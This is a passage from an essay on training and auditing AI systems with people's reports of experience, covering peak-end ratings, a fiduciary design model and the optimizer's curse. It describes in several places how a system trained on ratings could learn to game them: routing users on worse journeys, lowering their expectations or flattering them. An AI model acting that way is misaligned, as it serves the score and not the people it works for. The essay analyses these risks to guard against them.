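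Ratings that rely on memory also let a system raise its scores while making the experience worse. Suppose a navigation app asks for a rating at the end of each journey. One route takes twenty minutes at a steady −3, and another adds ten minutes at −1 along a quieter road. The second route contains more discomfort, −70 in total instead of −60, but under the peak-end rule its remembered score is −2 instead of −3. An app trained on these ratings would learn to send people along the longer route. No one would have to design this, because the training would reward whatever raised the ratings.

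Even an honest system would struggle to learn from late and infrequent reports. Someone who takes a chatbot's advice to retrain as a nurse can't say how it worked out for several years, and by then the developer will have replaced the chatbot many times. Her happiness will also depend on her colleagues, her health and her marriage. Small effects are hard to detect even in large groups. A randomized trial needs about 1,900 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.09 standard deviations, the size of the effect from deactivating Facebook.

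### Using later experience with care

Some of these problems have partial remedies. Experience sampling relies less on memory than a rating at the end of the month. Someone other than the system can decide when to ask for ratings. Random assignment can separate a system's effects from those of everything else in a person's life. To discourage a system from lowering expectations, a developer can record what people received, such as how much money they won or how long they waited, so that a rise in ratings without any other improvement looks suspicious. But none of these remedies protects against a pleasant illusion that people would reject if they understood it.

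A more cautious approach is to treat later experience as one signal among several. A system would still learn from choices, and use reports of feeling to identify the choices worth re-examining. On the video site, the user's ratings of 5 for clips and 6 for programmes could prompt the site to show her those figures and ask whether she would like the programmes at the top of the page. If she says yes, the site has learned something that it couldn't see from her clicks. If she says that she is too tired for anything but clips, it has learned that the evenings weren't comparable. Questions can be slanted too, but here she sees the figures and makes the decision herself.

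Another possibility is to keep reports of experience out of training and use them to audit the system. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) offers a legal model for this. A fiduciary, such as a doctor or a trustee, must act with loyalty and care towards the people who rely on her, because they can't supervise everything she does. The paper sets out a procedure for designing and auditing AI systems whose operators have such duties. The designer identifies the people the system serves, assesses their best interests and then makes the system loyal to those interests. Users' consent doesn't replace this assessment, since most people never read what they agree to, and a system trained to get clicks can learn to get uninformed consent.

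Benthall and Shekman leave open which systems the law should treat this way. In an audit of this kind, records of people's experience could be part of the evidence about their interests. An auditor might randomly assign volunteers to two versions of a chatbot, follow their moods for several months and ask what they had hoped to get from it. The system would never train on the results, so it could not learn to raise them.

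That protection weakens if the developer uses the audit to choose what to release. Suppose twenty versions are equally good and the audit has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the version with the highest score will look almost two points better than it is, an effect called the optimizer's curse. If the developer builds the next twenty versions from that one and repeats the process, the audit gradually becomes a form of training, and any version that happens to flatter users or lower their expectations will have an advantage. The auditor can reduce this risk by retesting the chosen version with new volunteers and different questions.

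An audit can show that one version leaves people feeling worse on average, but this does not give the developer authority to overrule a particular user who prefers it. She may use the chatbot to practise a language or prepare for a difficult conversation with her father, and expect to find it unpleasant. Kahneman and colleagues' warning about coercive power applies here too, since a company that can redefine millions of people's choices as errors has a great deal of power and often a financial interest in the result. Telling users what the audit found and making it easy to switch would help those who are making a mistake without taking the choice away from the others.
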